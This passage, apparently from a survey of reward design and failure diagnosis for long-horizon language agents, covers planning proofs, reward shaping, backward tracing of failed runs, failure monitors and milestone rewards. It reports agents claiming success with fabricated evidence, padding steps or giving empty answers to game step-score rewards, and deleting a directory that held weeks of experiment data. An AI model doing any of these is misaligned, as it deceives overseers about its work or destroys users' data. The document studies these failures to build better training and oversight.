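The second proposition extends this to *beam search*, which keeps several partial runs and ranks them by their total scores so far. If the search keeps eight runs, the construction has nine decoy moves that score 1 and one good move that scores 0. Decoys fill all eight places, and the search drops the good move before its reward appears. Keeping more runs doesn't help, because the construction can always include more decoys.

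For the third proposition, Wang and colleagues let the agent simulate what follows each candidate before it chooses. Looking one move past the candidate is enough to find the 100 in the table. So in some environments, every policy that relies on the local score earns nothing, while a short lookahead finds the best plan.

Lookahead has the same weakness further out. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead in a run of $H$ steps can lose at least

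$$R_{\max} \cdot \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. The construction places each reward just beyond what the agent can see. In a 40-step run with a lookahead of three steps, the agent can miss nine full rewards.

The propositions are correct but weaker than they may sound. In the first, Wang and colleagues fix the score and then design an environment to defeat it, which is possible for any score that ignores the environment. A greedy agent that used $Q^*$ as its score would choose perfectly. The lookahead agent succeeds because it has the environment's true transitions and rewards, which the local score leaves out. So the proofs show that a score without information about later events can be arbitrarily misleading, but not how misleading any real score is. They still matter for feedback,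 because a judge who rates steps by how plausible they look supplies such a score, and an agent trained to take the best-rated action each time will behave like the greedy agent in the proof.

### The trap experiments and FLARE

In their trap experiments with database questions, Wang and colleagues gave the agent a part of the database that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure.

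They built the traps without using an agent. For each question, they listed the possible first moves, gave each its local score, and checked in the database whether the answer was still reachable after that move and how far away it was. They required every question to have at least one safe first move.

The table gives the averages over three sets of questions. The last column is FLARE, the planning method that they propose.

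| Measure | Greedy choice | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Still reaches the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Wang and colleagues put beam search's high trap rate down to its adding up of local scores, which amplifies whatever is wrong with them.

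FLARE is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that estimates the value of a move by trying out many continuations. At each decision it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to eight possible actions.
2. The method runs 16 simulations of up to three moves each. To decide which branch to explore next, it adds a bonus for rarely tried actions to each action's average result so far:
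$$Q(s,a) + 1.4\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}}$$
Here $N$ counts how often the simulations have visited the state or tried the action.
3. A language model scores each simulated path as a whole by comparing it with others. If a very similar path already has a score, the method reuses that score.
4. The score counts towards the average of every action along the path, so a bad ending lowers the estimate for the first move.
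5. The agent carries out only the best first move, then plans again from where it has arrived.

Averaged over four models and two agent designs, accuracy on the hardest set of questions was 59.8% with greedy choice, 66.5% with simple lookahead and 71.8% with FLARE. The small Llama model with FLARE roughly matched the much larger GPT-4o with greedy choice in one agent design (58.1% against 58.2%) and beat it in the other (73.9% against 68.6%).

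A move could count as a trap only if it had one of the highest local scores, and greedy choice always takes the move with the highest score. The 55.6% therefore reflects how often the score was misleading on these questions, and it doesn't measure how a language model would choose on its own. Most questions in two of the three sets also need only one to four moves, so "long-horizon" here means much shorter runs than a 40-step coding task or an agent's weeks in a Pokémon cave.

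FLARE also needs a way to try out moves without consequences. A database makes this easy, and a coding agent can often work on a copy of the project. But the research agent with money for only one dataset can't buy both to see which works better.

Wang and colleagues also read 50 failed runs for each method on each set of questions. With greedy choice and beam search, most failures came from a tempting early move. With FLARE, which looks ahead, such moves caused far fewer failures, and a larger share came from loops or from stopping too early.

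### Is step-by-step reasoning really greedy?

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not planning. But they define a reasoning policy as one that chooses greedily, and their experiments implement that definition. A model that writes "if I buy this dataset, I won't have figures from before the law" has considered a consequence before acting, which the definition doesn't allow for. The models they tested, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also date from before developers routinely trained models to reason at length before answering.

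Their own comparison on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, gives a reason for doubt:

| Method on ALFWorld | Success |
|---|---|
| ReAct (reasoning and acting in turn) | 61.3% |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7% |
| ReAct with ordinary tree search | 73.5% |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 77.4% |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8% |

The trained policy runs no search while it acts, yet it comes within 0.4 percentage points of FLARE, a gap of less than one task out of the 200 on which Wang and colleagues tested each method. They credit the trained policy with "partial" lookahead, so they accept that training can teach a model some of the planning that FLARE does explicitly.

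*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) gives the claim some support. It reconstructed the search trees that language models wrote out while playing four-in-a-row and compared them with the moves the models chose. The models wrote down deep lines of play, but a short-sighted rule accounted for their moves, whereas stronger human players rely on looking further ahead. One suggested explanation is that the models react to obvious threats without using the value of a final position to choose the first move. Careful planning in the record of a run therefore does not prove that the planning guided the agent's actions.

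*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for signs of the final answer inside models during reasoning. On tasks that combine several steps, the early signals predicted the answer at close to chance. On other tasks, the models had a rough representation of the answer early on, but no precise plan for reaching it. This is weaker evidence of greed, because a person who works out a route on paper doesn't know it before starting either, and may still write down the whole route before taking a step.

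Google's Gemini similarly solved the Team Rocket Hideout by writing out the whole path. So short-sightedness seems to be a common tendency that depends on the training and on what the model has to produce, rather than something built into reasoning itself.

### Preferences that no step reward can express

Even a judge with perfect foresight cannot turn some preferences between whole runs into step rewards if each reward may depend only on the current situation (a *Markov reward*). In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express some orderings of trajectories or some sets of acceptable policies. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

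For example, an agent writing two modules of a program may use date library A or B, as long as both modules use the same one. Either choice is fine by itself, so the runs AA and BB are good, but AB and BA are bad because they mix the libraries. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the rewards for choosing A or B in the first module, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ the rewards for the same choices in the second. The total reward for the two good runs is $x_A + y_A + x_B + y_B$. The total for the two bad runs is the same, so the good runs cannot both score higher than both bad ones.

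The argument applies only if whoever scores the second module can't see which library the first one uses. Abel and colleagues deliberately leave out rewards that depend on the history, because they doubt that an agent could learn from such rewards in general when the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a judge who reads the entire transcript, but it does apply to a scorer that receives only the latest step or a summary that omits the choice of library.

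Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is by generating random tasks in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. If that carries over to larger tasks, scores that ignore the history will do worst where several quite different plans are all good. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines the same kind of limit for tasks that combine several objectives or where risk matters.

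### Step bonuses that change the best plan

Trainers often add small rewards for intermediate progress, because an agent rewarded only at the end may rarely succeed and so learn slowly. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its goal. To encourage progress, the trainer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains a point. With no time limit, riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who saw this happen in an experiment. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it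 rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. In a similar example from Brown University (2024), a robot footballer that gets a bonus for touching the ball vibrates against it and never tries to score.

A bonus for sensible-looking steps does the same to a language agent. Suppose the agent with the date test earns 1 for the repair and 0.01 for every step a judge finds reasonable. If it makes the repair in three steps, it ends with 1.03. If it first makes 37 tidy but needless edits, it ends with 1.40. It can also earn more by splitting the same work into smaller steps.

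Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses avoid this. The trainer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and pays the agent for the change from one state to the next:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is below 1 if later rewards count for less and equals 1 if they count in full. Bonuses of this form never change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus may give a worse policy the highest total reward, unless the trainer knows more about the environment. For the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each move forward must fall by 3 with each move back. A round trip then lowers the total reward by 2 points, as it did before the trainer added any bonus.

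If later rewards count in full, the potentials at the steps in between cancel, as in the performance difference lemma, and the bonuses over a whole run add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential at the end is set to zero, every run from the same start receives the same total bonus, however many steps it takes.

Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be $V^*$ itself, because the agent's reward for each step would then be, on average, exactly minus its regret. Nobody knows $V^*$ for a long coding or research task, but a judge can estimate how promising the situation looks after each step, and the trainer can reward the agent for the change in that estimate. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the agent earns 0.1, which it loses again if the estimate falls back to 0.4. A poor estimate may slow training or misdirect it for a while, but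 it cannot make a worse plan earn more reward in the end, whereas giving points for good-looking steps can.

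## Finding the decision that spoiled the run

Rewarding an agent for changes in how promising its situation looks requires identifying where in the run its prospects fell. Anyone who reads a failed run afterwards has to do the same. Starting from the failure and going backwards works better than reading from step 1 onwards, because under a bad plan each step looks like a sensible response to the one before.

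### Reading a failed run backwards

1. Find the first visible symptom, the earliest point where the record shows that something is wrong. It may be an error message, a failed check or a total that can't be right, and it may come long before the end.
2. Trace the symptom back. Ask which earlier step produced it and what that step took for granted, and keep asking until you reach a choice or assumption that doesn't rest on an earlier error.
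3. Mark the last point at which a change of approach would still have saved the run, given the remaining budget and anything the agent could no longer undo.
4. Check whether the agent had the information it needed when it made the choice, or could have got it cheaply. If not, the choice may have been sound and the run unlucky.

The tracing step follows the annotation guide in *CodeTracer*. Its annotators worked back from the failing test until the preceding steps contained no error or the cause lay outside the agent's decisions. When a download failed, for example, they blamed the agent only if it could have taken another route. They had a reference solution (a known good way of doing the task) and could enter the agent's environment to settle doubtful cases.

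An investigator can easily stop tracing too soon. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. *AgentTrace* (2026) gives a small example in which one step adds a faulty line to a program, a reviewer approves it, and a test run then reports a syntax error. A language model asked for the root cause picked the test run.

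Blaming the earliest error in the record can also be wrong, because the agent may have recovered from it. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators therefore went through each run twice, first marking every failure and then looking for the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. In one run, an older dataset had attributed the failure to a step that the agent later recovered from by switching from a web-browsing helper to a file-reading one. The run failed because of a later error involving a file path that the agent had invented. Annotating a run this way took 20 to 24 minutes on average.

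### A website in the wrong directory

The most detailed figures on when runs go wrong come from Zhao and colleagues. They combined seven models with three harnesses and ran all 21 pairs on 89 command-line tasks, which gave them 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. In each of them, annotators marked three points:

| Point | Meaning | Median step | Step in the case below |
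|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that led to the failure, not necessarily the first error | 7 | 2 |
| Lock-in | The point after which no correct recovery follows | about 12 | 6 |
| First visible sign | The first evidence of the failure in the record | about 16 | 23 |

In the case in the last column, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history Git tracks. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was, but the agent assumed it had worked. At step 6, it tried to set up a branch, a separate line of work in the repository, and then started building the site. It wrote every page without an error from step 7 to step 22. At step 23, it tried to record the files in Git and learned that it was not in a repository.

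The backwards trace starts at step 23, where the symptom shows that all the pages are in the wrong place, though the pages themselves may be fine. The agent put them there because it believed it was inside the repository, and that belief goes back to step 2. No earlier step contains an error, so the trace ends at step 2. The agent could easily have checked, since one short command prints the current directory. Git also normally reports an error when someone tries to create a branch outside a repository, but the published record shows no such message at step 6, so the terminal may have lost a warning.

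Most runs left little time for recovery, with a median gap of one step between the decisive error and lock-in. This median is smaller than the difference between the two medians in the table because the gaps varied so much. In 39% of the runs, lock-in came at the decisive error, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

These figures depend on hindsight. A run can count as locked in while recovery is still possible. At step 10, the agent with the website could still have moved its pages into the repository. The agent with the failing date test locked in around step 10, but it could have made the repair as late as step 38. Lock-in therefore describes the agent's persistence, whereas the third step of the procedure is to find the last moment when a warning or a better habit could have changed the result.

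The labels have weaknesses too. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted them, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled the final labels. The two agreed closely, but they started from the same draft, so both may have kept its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that timed out or broke off, which may have removed some of the runs that were stuck longest. The models, all from 2025, solved between 19% and 45% of the tasks depending on the harness, so the timings may not hold for current agents.

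### What the agent could have checked

Zhao and colleagues found that most decisive errors came from ignoring or misreading available information, which answers the last question of the procedure for the typical run. Their finer categories show what to look for. The largest is the *false premise*, an unverified assumption about the task or the environment, which accounts for 30.7% of all decisive errors. Neglect of a stated requirement accounts for 14.9%. Misread output, ignored contrary evidence and acting before a basic check each account for around 4%. By contrast, 24.0% happened because the agent lacked the knowledge it needed.

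In one false-premise case, an agent running on Gemini had to create a shared folder at a given location and set access rules for it. It began its command with sudo, a program that lets ordinary users act as administrator. The system replied that it could not find sudo, which meant only that the program was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, built the folder in its home directory instead and spent the next steps setting the right owner, group and rules. Its final check showed that the rules were correct, but the folder was in the wrong place.

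The record contains two clues that the premise was wrong. At step 2, the agent tried in one command to create the folder without sudo and then add a user group with sudo. The only error message concerned sudo, so the folder had apparently been created. The final listing also shows that the agent's home directory was the administrator's, so the agent almost certainly had full permission. A reader who checked only whether each command fit the agent's stated belief would have missed both clues.

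### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In the other 82%, the agent carried on:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
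| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem is the most wasteful of these behaviours. The agent detects that something is wrong and tries one plausible repair after another without reconsidering its diagnosis, as the agent with the date test did. This behaviour and repeating the same approach together take up 68% of the steps after lock-in, although they dominate only 39% of the failed runs.

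Fabrication can hide the symptom that the first step of the procedure looks for. It appeared in 26% of failures, including those where it was not the main behaviour, and 84% of it began at or after lock-in. Because the agent's closing message may be false, the search for a symptom should start from the files, test results or database entries the agent left behind.

Successful runs contain errors too, and 71% of them recovered from at least one. Error signals appeared about equally often in both groups, in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on acting on the signals. Part of the gap comes from how they count, however, because a failed run typically had only about twelve steps before lock-in, while a successful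 run never locks in, so the agent has the whole run to respond.

*CodeTracer* also found that ineffective steps made up 22% of solved runs and 40% of unsolved ones, while the agents' exploration was only slightly less useful in the unsolved runs. So agents in failed runs still gathered relevant evidence but used it less effectively.

### Failures without a wrong step

Tracing assumes there is a bad decision to find. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and biological data analysis. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, which guards against hindsight bias better than Zhao and colleagues' labels do. They then looked for the first mistake in each run.

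In about 43% of the failed runs (588), the annotators marked no first mistake, so they must have accepted every step. Rahman and colleagues describe these runs as failures that build up gradually. Some may contain mistakes that the annotators overlooked, but the figure is the best available estimate of the share of failed runs whose steps all look sensible to a careful reader. The procedure can't identify a single decision that spoiled such a run, so a judge has to compare the whole run with another way of doing the task.

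The agent failed the task in 69.5% of runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the error in its later reasoning. Mistakes were also more likely after other mistakes. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In command-line work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Model judges classified each mistake as either new or a consequence of an earlier one. They classified 69% of reasoning errors as new, but only 35% of faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands. A reader who has traced a failure to an invalid command should therefore usually look further back for the mistake that caused it.

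Noticing the mistake did not help much. In software engineering, agents went on to solve the task in 76% of cases whether or not they had noticed it. In command-line work, they solved it in 18% of cases when they had noticed the mistake and 16% when they had not. This fits Zhao and colleagues' results only if responding to a signal means more than acknowledging it. The agent with the date test acknowledged at every turn that the test still failed, but that did not lead it to check the library. The two studies are not independent, though, since both reuse runs from *CodeTracer*.

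Rahman and colleagues also report that 84% of failed runs in the two coding domains ended on a step that looked correct. In around half of these runs, no step was marked wrong, so the last one necessarily counted as correct. Still, the last steps of a run are a poor guide to what went wrong.

A passing run can also hide a bad decision. In one case, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The build succeeded and the run counted as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. A reviewer who starts from failing tests would miss this, so irreversible actions are worth checking even when the result is good.

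Language models are not yet reliable at this kind of reading. The best of six frontier models found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of the faulty software runs and 32.3% of the command-line runs, though the models came within three steps of it in about half. Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small 4-billion-parameter model, on their labels. Scout located mistakes better than the frontier models and could also pick the most promising of several attempts at a task. On one terminal benchmark, picking attempts this way raised success to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by the strongest agents. On a software benchmark, success rose only from 76.8% to 78.0%.

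### Testing the diagnosis by running the agent again

Calling a step decisive is a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently there, and a judge can sometimes test that claim. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces the suspected step with a corrected version and lets the agent redo everything after it. If at least one of several corrections turns the failure into a success, the step counts as responsible. In the website example, the correction would be a command at step 2 that actually enters the repository.

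This test can give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose the agent would succeed one time in five if it restarted from the suspected step with no correction. Then there is a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed, so a harmless step would usually appear to have caused the failure. The remedy is to rerun the original step equally often and compare the success rates. Shah's method is similar in that it measures how far a changed step shifts the whole distribution of results.

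*CodeTracer* tested its automatic diagnoses more directly by giving them to the same agent as a hint for a new attempt with the same budget. Success on previously failed tasks rose for all the models. Here too, the fair comparison is with a new attempt without a hint.

### Can a monitor catch the mistake in time?

If the decisive error comes at step 7 of 27, catching it early would save a lot of work. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor to test whether this is possible. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the beginning of a run without knowing how it ended and judged whether the run had already locked in. They tested it on 2,659 beginnings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

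The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it missed most of the failures. It caught 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. The requirements helped most with errors that can't be detected without them. The share caught rose from 3% to 22% for neglected requirements and from 15% to 32% for false premises. But the monitor mostly confirmed failures that had already happened. Its median lead time was zero, and at best 8.7% of failures triggered an alarm before lock-in.

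Much better results have been reported for other monitors, but the usual measure makes them look better than they are. It gives the chance that a monitor rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show that a predictor can score 0.945 without reading the run, just by knowing which tasks a given model usually fails. When they compared failed and successful runs by the same model on the same task, monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run. In their simulations, stopping runs early was worthwhile only with a score of at least about 0.84 or 0.93, depending on the budget. Prediction improved later in the run, but it was worse for stronger models, and for the two strongest of 17 it was no better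 than guessing. Newer agents may therefore be harder to monitor than the ones Zhao and colleagues studied.

Even an accurate alarm can do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, had a monitor that scored 0.94 on the usual measure. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, this cut one model's success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best, because the interruptions derailed runs that would have succeeded. If $p$ is the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that it rescues, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils, intervening helps only when

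$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the intervention turned 12% of failing runs into successes and 56% of successful runs into failures, so it could raise the overall success rate only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and its success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points in the full test.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. The formula favours actions that rarely spoil a good run. Asking the agent to print its current directory or list the installed packages takes a step or two and leaves its work intact, so this kind of check can be worthwhile even when the alarm is often wrong.

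## Judging how the task was divided

When careful annotators accept every step of a failed run, the agent may have divided the task badly. The division includes the parts the agent chose, the order in which it worked on them, and how it decided that each was finished. Agents that write no plan still divide their work, and a judge can find the boundaries by noting where the agent's immediate goal changes.

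### Four checks on a division

Each part needs an end that someone can test without relying on the agent's opinion. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) splits work into stages and states what must be true before and after each one. Code checks these conditions where it can, and a language model judges the rest. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) relies on changes that the environment reports, such as a simulated household robot picking up an object. In the failing date test example, "fix the export module" has no such end because the module isn't broken, but "find out whether the exported file contains the time zone" can be answered yes or no by looking at the file once.

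Each subtask should come after the ones it depends on. Editing the export module makes sense only if the module is at fault, but the agent began editing it at step 3 and didn't look inside the exported file until step 9.

An agent should start early on the part most likely to make the project fail, especially if that part takes few steps. Suppose a research agent needs rent data from before 2019 and code to analyze it. Looking for the data takes 5 steps, and there is a 40% chance it doesn't exist. Writing the code takes 20 steps and always works. If the agent writes the code first, it always uses 25 steps. If it looks for the data first, it uses 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 17 steps on average. In general, if the parts are independent and any failure ends the project, the order that uses the fewest steps on average ranks the parts by chance of failure divided by number of steps, from highest to lowest.

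The size of each part also matters. A part is too large if the agent can use up its budget there without reaching a test, as it did in the export module. It is too small if nobody learns anything new from finishing it, as with moving the date formatting into a helper function.

A better division of the date test would be:

1. Compare the installed packages with the requirements file. This ends when the agent knows whether they match.
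2. If they match, look in the exported file to see whether the time zone is lost in writing or in reading.
3. Repair whatever is at fault, and rerun the test.

A well-divided run can still fail through bad execution, so *HIPIF* (2026) penalises bad subgoals and bad execution separately. Its execution penalty applies when the agent repeats an action under the same subgoal and gets the same result. The agent with the date test would mostly have escaped this penalty, because it kept making different edits.

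### How the scoring rule favours one division over another

Step scores don't measure any of these four properties. When a trainer combines step scores into one score for the run, that score can reward the agent for dividing its work badly.

Suppose an agent does the same work, with the same single mistake, in either 5 or 20 steps. In the first two columns of figures, a correct step scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. The next two columns use graded scores of 0.95 for a correct step and 0.2 for the wrong one.

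| Rule | 5 steps (1 or 0) | 20 steps (1 or 0) | 5 steps (graded) | 20 steps (graded) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.91 | Many steps |
| Sum | 4 | 19 | 4.00 | 18.25 | Many steps, strongly |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Neither |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | Few steps, if scores are graded |

The minimum is neutral only if the scorer is reliable. If the scorer wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, a faultless run of 5 steps has a 90% chance of having every step accepted, while a faultless run of 20 steps has only a 67% chance.

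Another option is to use only the last step's score. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends this when each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, since the last estimate covers the whole solution. The number of steps then has no direct effect, but the score only predicts the outcome and doesn't measure how well the task was divided.

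The choice of rule makes little difference when picking the best of many finished solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) did this for mathematics problems with 1,860 solutions each. Accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 78.2% whether it used the product or the minimum of the step scores, and whether or not it counted neutral steps as good. The rule matters much more in training, because the model can change how it divides its work.

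In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on mathematics, adding the sum of its step scores to a reward for correct answers. The model learned to write long strings of tiny steps, some only a single word or an emoji. One such step scored only 0.13, but because the scores were summed, even that increased the reward. The model ended up less accurate than one trained with only the reward for correct answers.

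One of their remedies subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, both runs in the table score −0.7, so splitting the work no longer raises the score.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared training on the sum of step scores with training on their minimum. Training with the sum collapsed at about step 25, while training with the minimum stayed stable for over 200 steps. But when the step scorer was the only source of reward, the model eventually exploited the minimum too, by giving empty answers or writing "Thank you", since such answers contain no wrong step.

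### Step inflation in ScalePRM

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, studied the mean in a more cautious form. A judge model marked each step of a mathematics solution as correct or incorrect and then gave a verdict on the answer. The share of correct steps made up 40% of the reward and the verdict 60%:

$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \cdot \text{verdict}$$

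Both the reward and the number of steps rose throughout training, as the model split simple operations into more and more sub-steps. Of the four reward designs compared, this one led to the lowest accuracy, lower than with the verdict alone.

In one problem, the model had to find the number bases in which 17 divides 97. It reached the correct answer in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Converting the two numbers to base 10 went from two steps to nine. The longer solution also wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. If the judge marks that one step as wrong, the deduction is 0.4/39, or about 0.01, which is about half of what it would be in the 19-step solution.

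In the example with one mistake, splitting 5 steps into 20 raises this reward by only 0.06. The training method probably magnified such gains. It compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their spread. When all 16 verdicts are the same, the rewards differ only by the share of correct steps, and the division enlarges even small differences.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues saw the opposite fault when they divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The model then put its whole solution into a single step.

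### From mathematics to agents

These experiments used mathematics models, whose output sets where each step ends, so splitting a step takes almost no extra work. But an agent's step calls a tool and uses up budget. The arithmetic of the mean and the sum is the same for agents, but the effect may differ in size.

The closest evidence from agents comes from Wang, Friedland and colleagues, who reward a coding agent for each stage whose end condition holds. A language model judges some of the conditions, so the agent can try to look as if it has met them. If a condition asks for repeated attempts at a repair, for example, the agent can just run the same test several times. The researchers therefore penalise repeated and empty commands. When they trained without this penalty, repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, and the agent solved 49.4% of a set of software tasks,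 compared with 56.0% with the penalty. This shows that agents learn to pad their runs, though the reward here was for stages and not for the mean of step scores.

Other training methods limit how much reward an agent can get from padding. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent a reward of 0.1 per tool call, for up to ten calls. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a judge that can look things up, and rewards its tool use only if the final judgement is correct. The judge searched too much without that condition, and too little when it was rewarded for the outcome alone.

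### How MileGPO finds milestones

A trainer can also reward the agent for reaching *milestones*, intermediate states that mark real progress. Splitting a step then earns nothing extra unless it creates another milestone, but someone has to decide what counts as one. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, infer the milestones from a group of runs on the same task:

1. The agent attempts the task eight times. The method merges the runs into one map, whose points are the states the agent saw and whose arrows are its moves.
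2. Any state before the end that a successful run visited is a candidate milestone. Its score is higher if runs that visit it succeed more often than average, if many of the successful runs visit it, and if it is well connected on the map.
3. A state is a candidate trap if only failed runs visited it, and either several did or one kept coming back.
4. A move earns credit for bringing the agent closer to a high-scoring milestone, and loses credit for bringing it closer to a trap.
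5. The method rechecks each milestone. It asks whether the moves into that state made progress towards the goal, and whether they led to success more often than other moves from the same starting point.

The recheck matters because the first score can be misleading. Suppose four of eight shopping runs succeed, and four runs, three of them successful, open a certain product page. The page scores 0.25 for its above-average success rate (75% against 50%) and 0.75 because three of the four successful runs visited it. The search page where every run starts scores 0 for its average success rate and 1 because every successful run visited it, so the two pages tie at 1 before the method counts connections.

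Qian and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld (the simulated household) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The baseline, GraphGPO, uses the same map but rewards only closeness to the goal.

| Training method | Success on new ALFWorld tasks | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, without milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones and traps, all weighted equally | 89.7% | 73.8% |
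| Weighted by score | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Weighted and rechecked | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Unchecked milestones did slightly worse than no milestones. The full method's gains are modest and come from one training run per method. GraphGPO's own developers reported 78.65% on WebShop, and compared with that figure the full method would show no gain.

### Milestones that belong to a poor plan

MileGPO can learn only from what the successful runs in a group did. If all eight runs fail, it has no milestones, and if the successful runs include wasted steps, it may treat those steps as progress. One successful WebShop run took 28 steps to buy a shirt, and 22 of them changed nothing on the page.

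Qian and colleagues compare this run with a failed one that took five steps. With the recheck switched off, their method gives more credit to the successful run's first search, which kept to the requested price limit, than to the failed run's, which did not. But both searches led to the same $16.99 shirt. Only the successful run selected the "youth" fit, so the missing selection is a more likely cause of the failure than the search. A method that assigns credit based on which states successful runs visited can easily credit the wrong decision.

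MileGPO also doesn't penalize the agent for moving away from a milestone, so the agent can earn the same credit again by coming back. The same fault let the simulated bicycle collect reward by riding back and forth. Qian and colleagues limit the effect by capping the milestone credit and comparing each move only with other moves from the same state.

Milestones taken from the agent's own plan also carry the risk that the agent will reach them all without solving the problem. In the date test, the agent could plan to write the time zone explicitly, try the other notation and move the formatting into a helper function. Each of these milestones has a testable end and the agent would reach all three, but the test would still fail.

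Wang, Friedland and colleagues keep stage rewards small enough that the outcome counts for more. Leaving aside the penalty for empty commands, steps in a failed run score at most −0.8 and steps in a successful run score at least 0.5. But stage rewards also apply when every attempt at a task fails, and then they are the only difference in score between attempts. If every attempt patched the export module, training would favour those that patched it most thoroughly. The researchers reward the planning phase only for the outcome, though, so the doomed plan itself would gain nothing.

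The share of stages passed is also a mean, and it depends on how many stages the agent writes. In one task that Wang, Friedland and colleagues chose as an illustration, this share rose over training from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6, before the model solved the task with 5 of 5. When the share rose from 4 of 7 to 5 of 6, the agent passed one more stage but also planned one fewer.

Before rewarding a set of milestones, a judge can check that reaching all of them would complete the task and that an agent couldn't complete it without them. The three milestones for the date test fail both checks.

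## Judging exploration and turning back

However well an agent divides a task, some of its attempts will fail. It needs to find this out through quick tests and then go back, but both tend to score badly when a judge looks at one step at a time. A test often returns an error or finds nothing, and going back removes work that the judge has already counted as progress.

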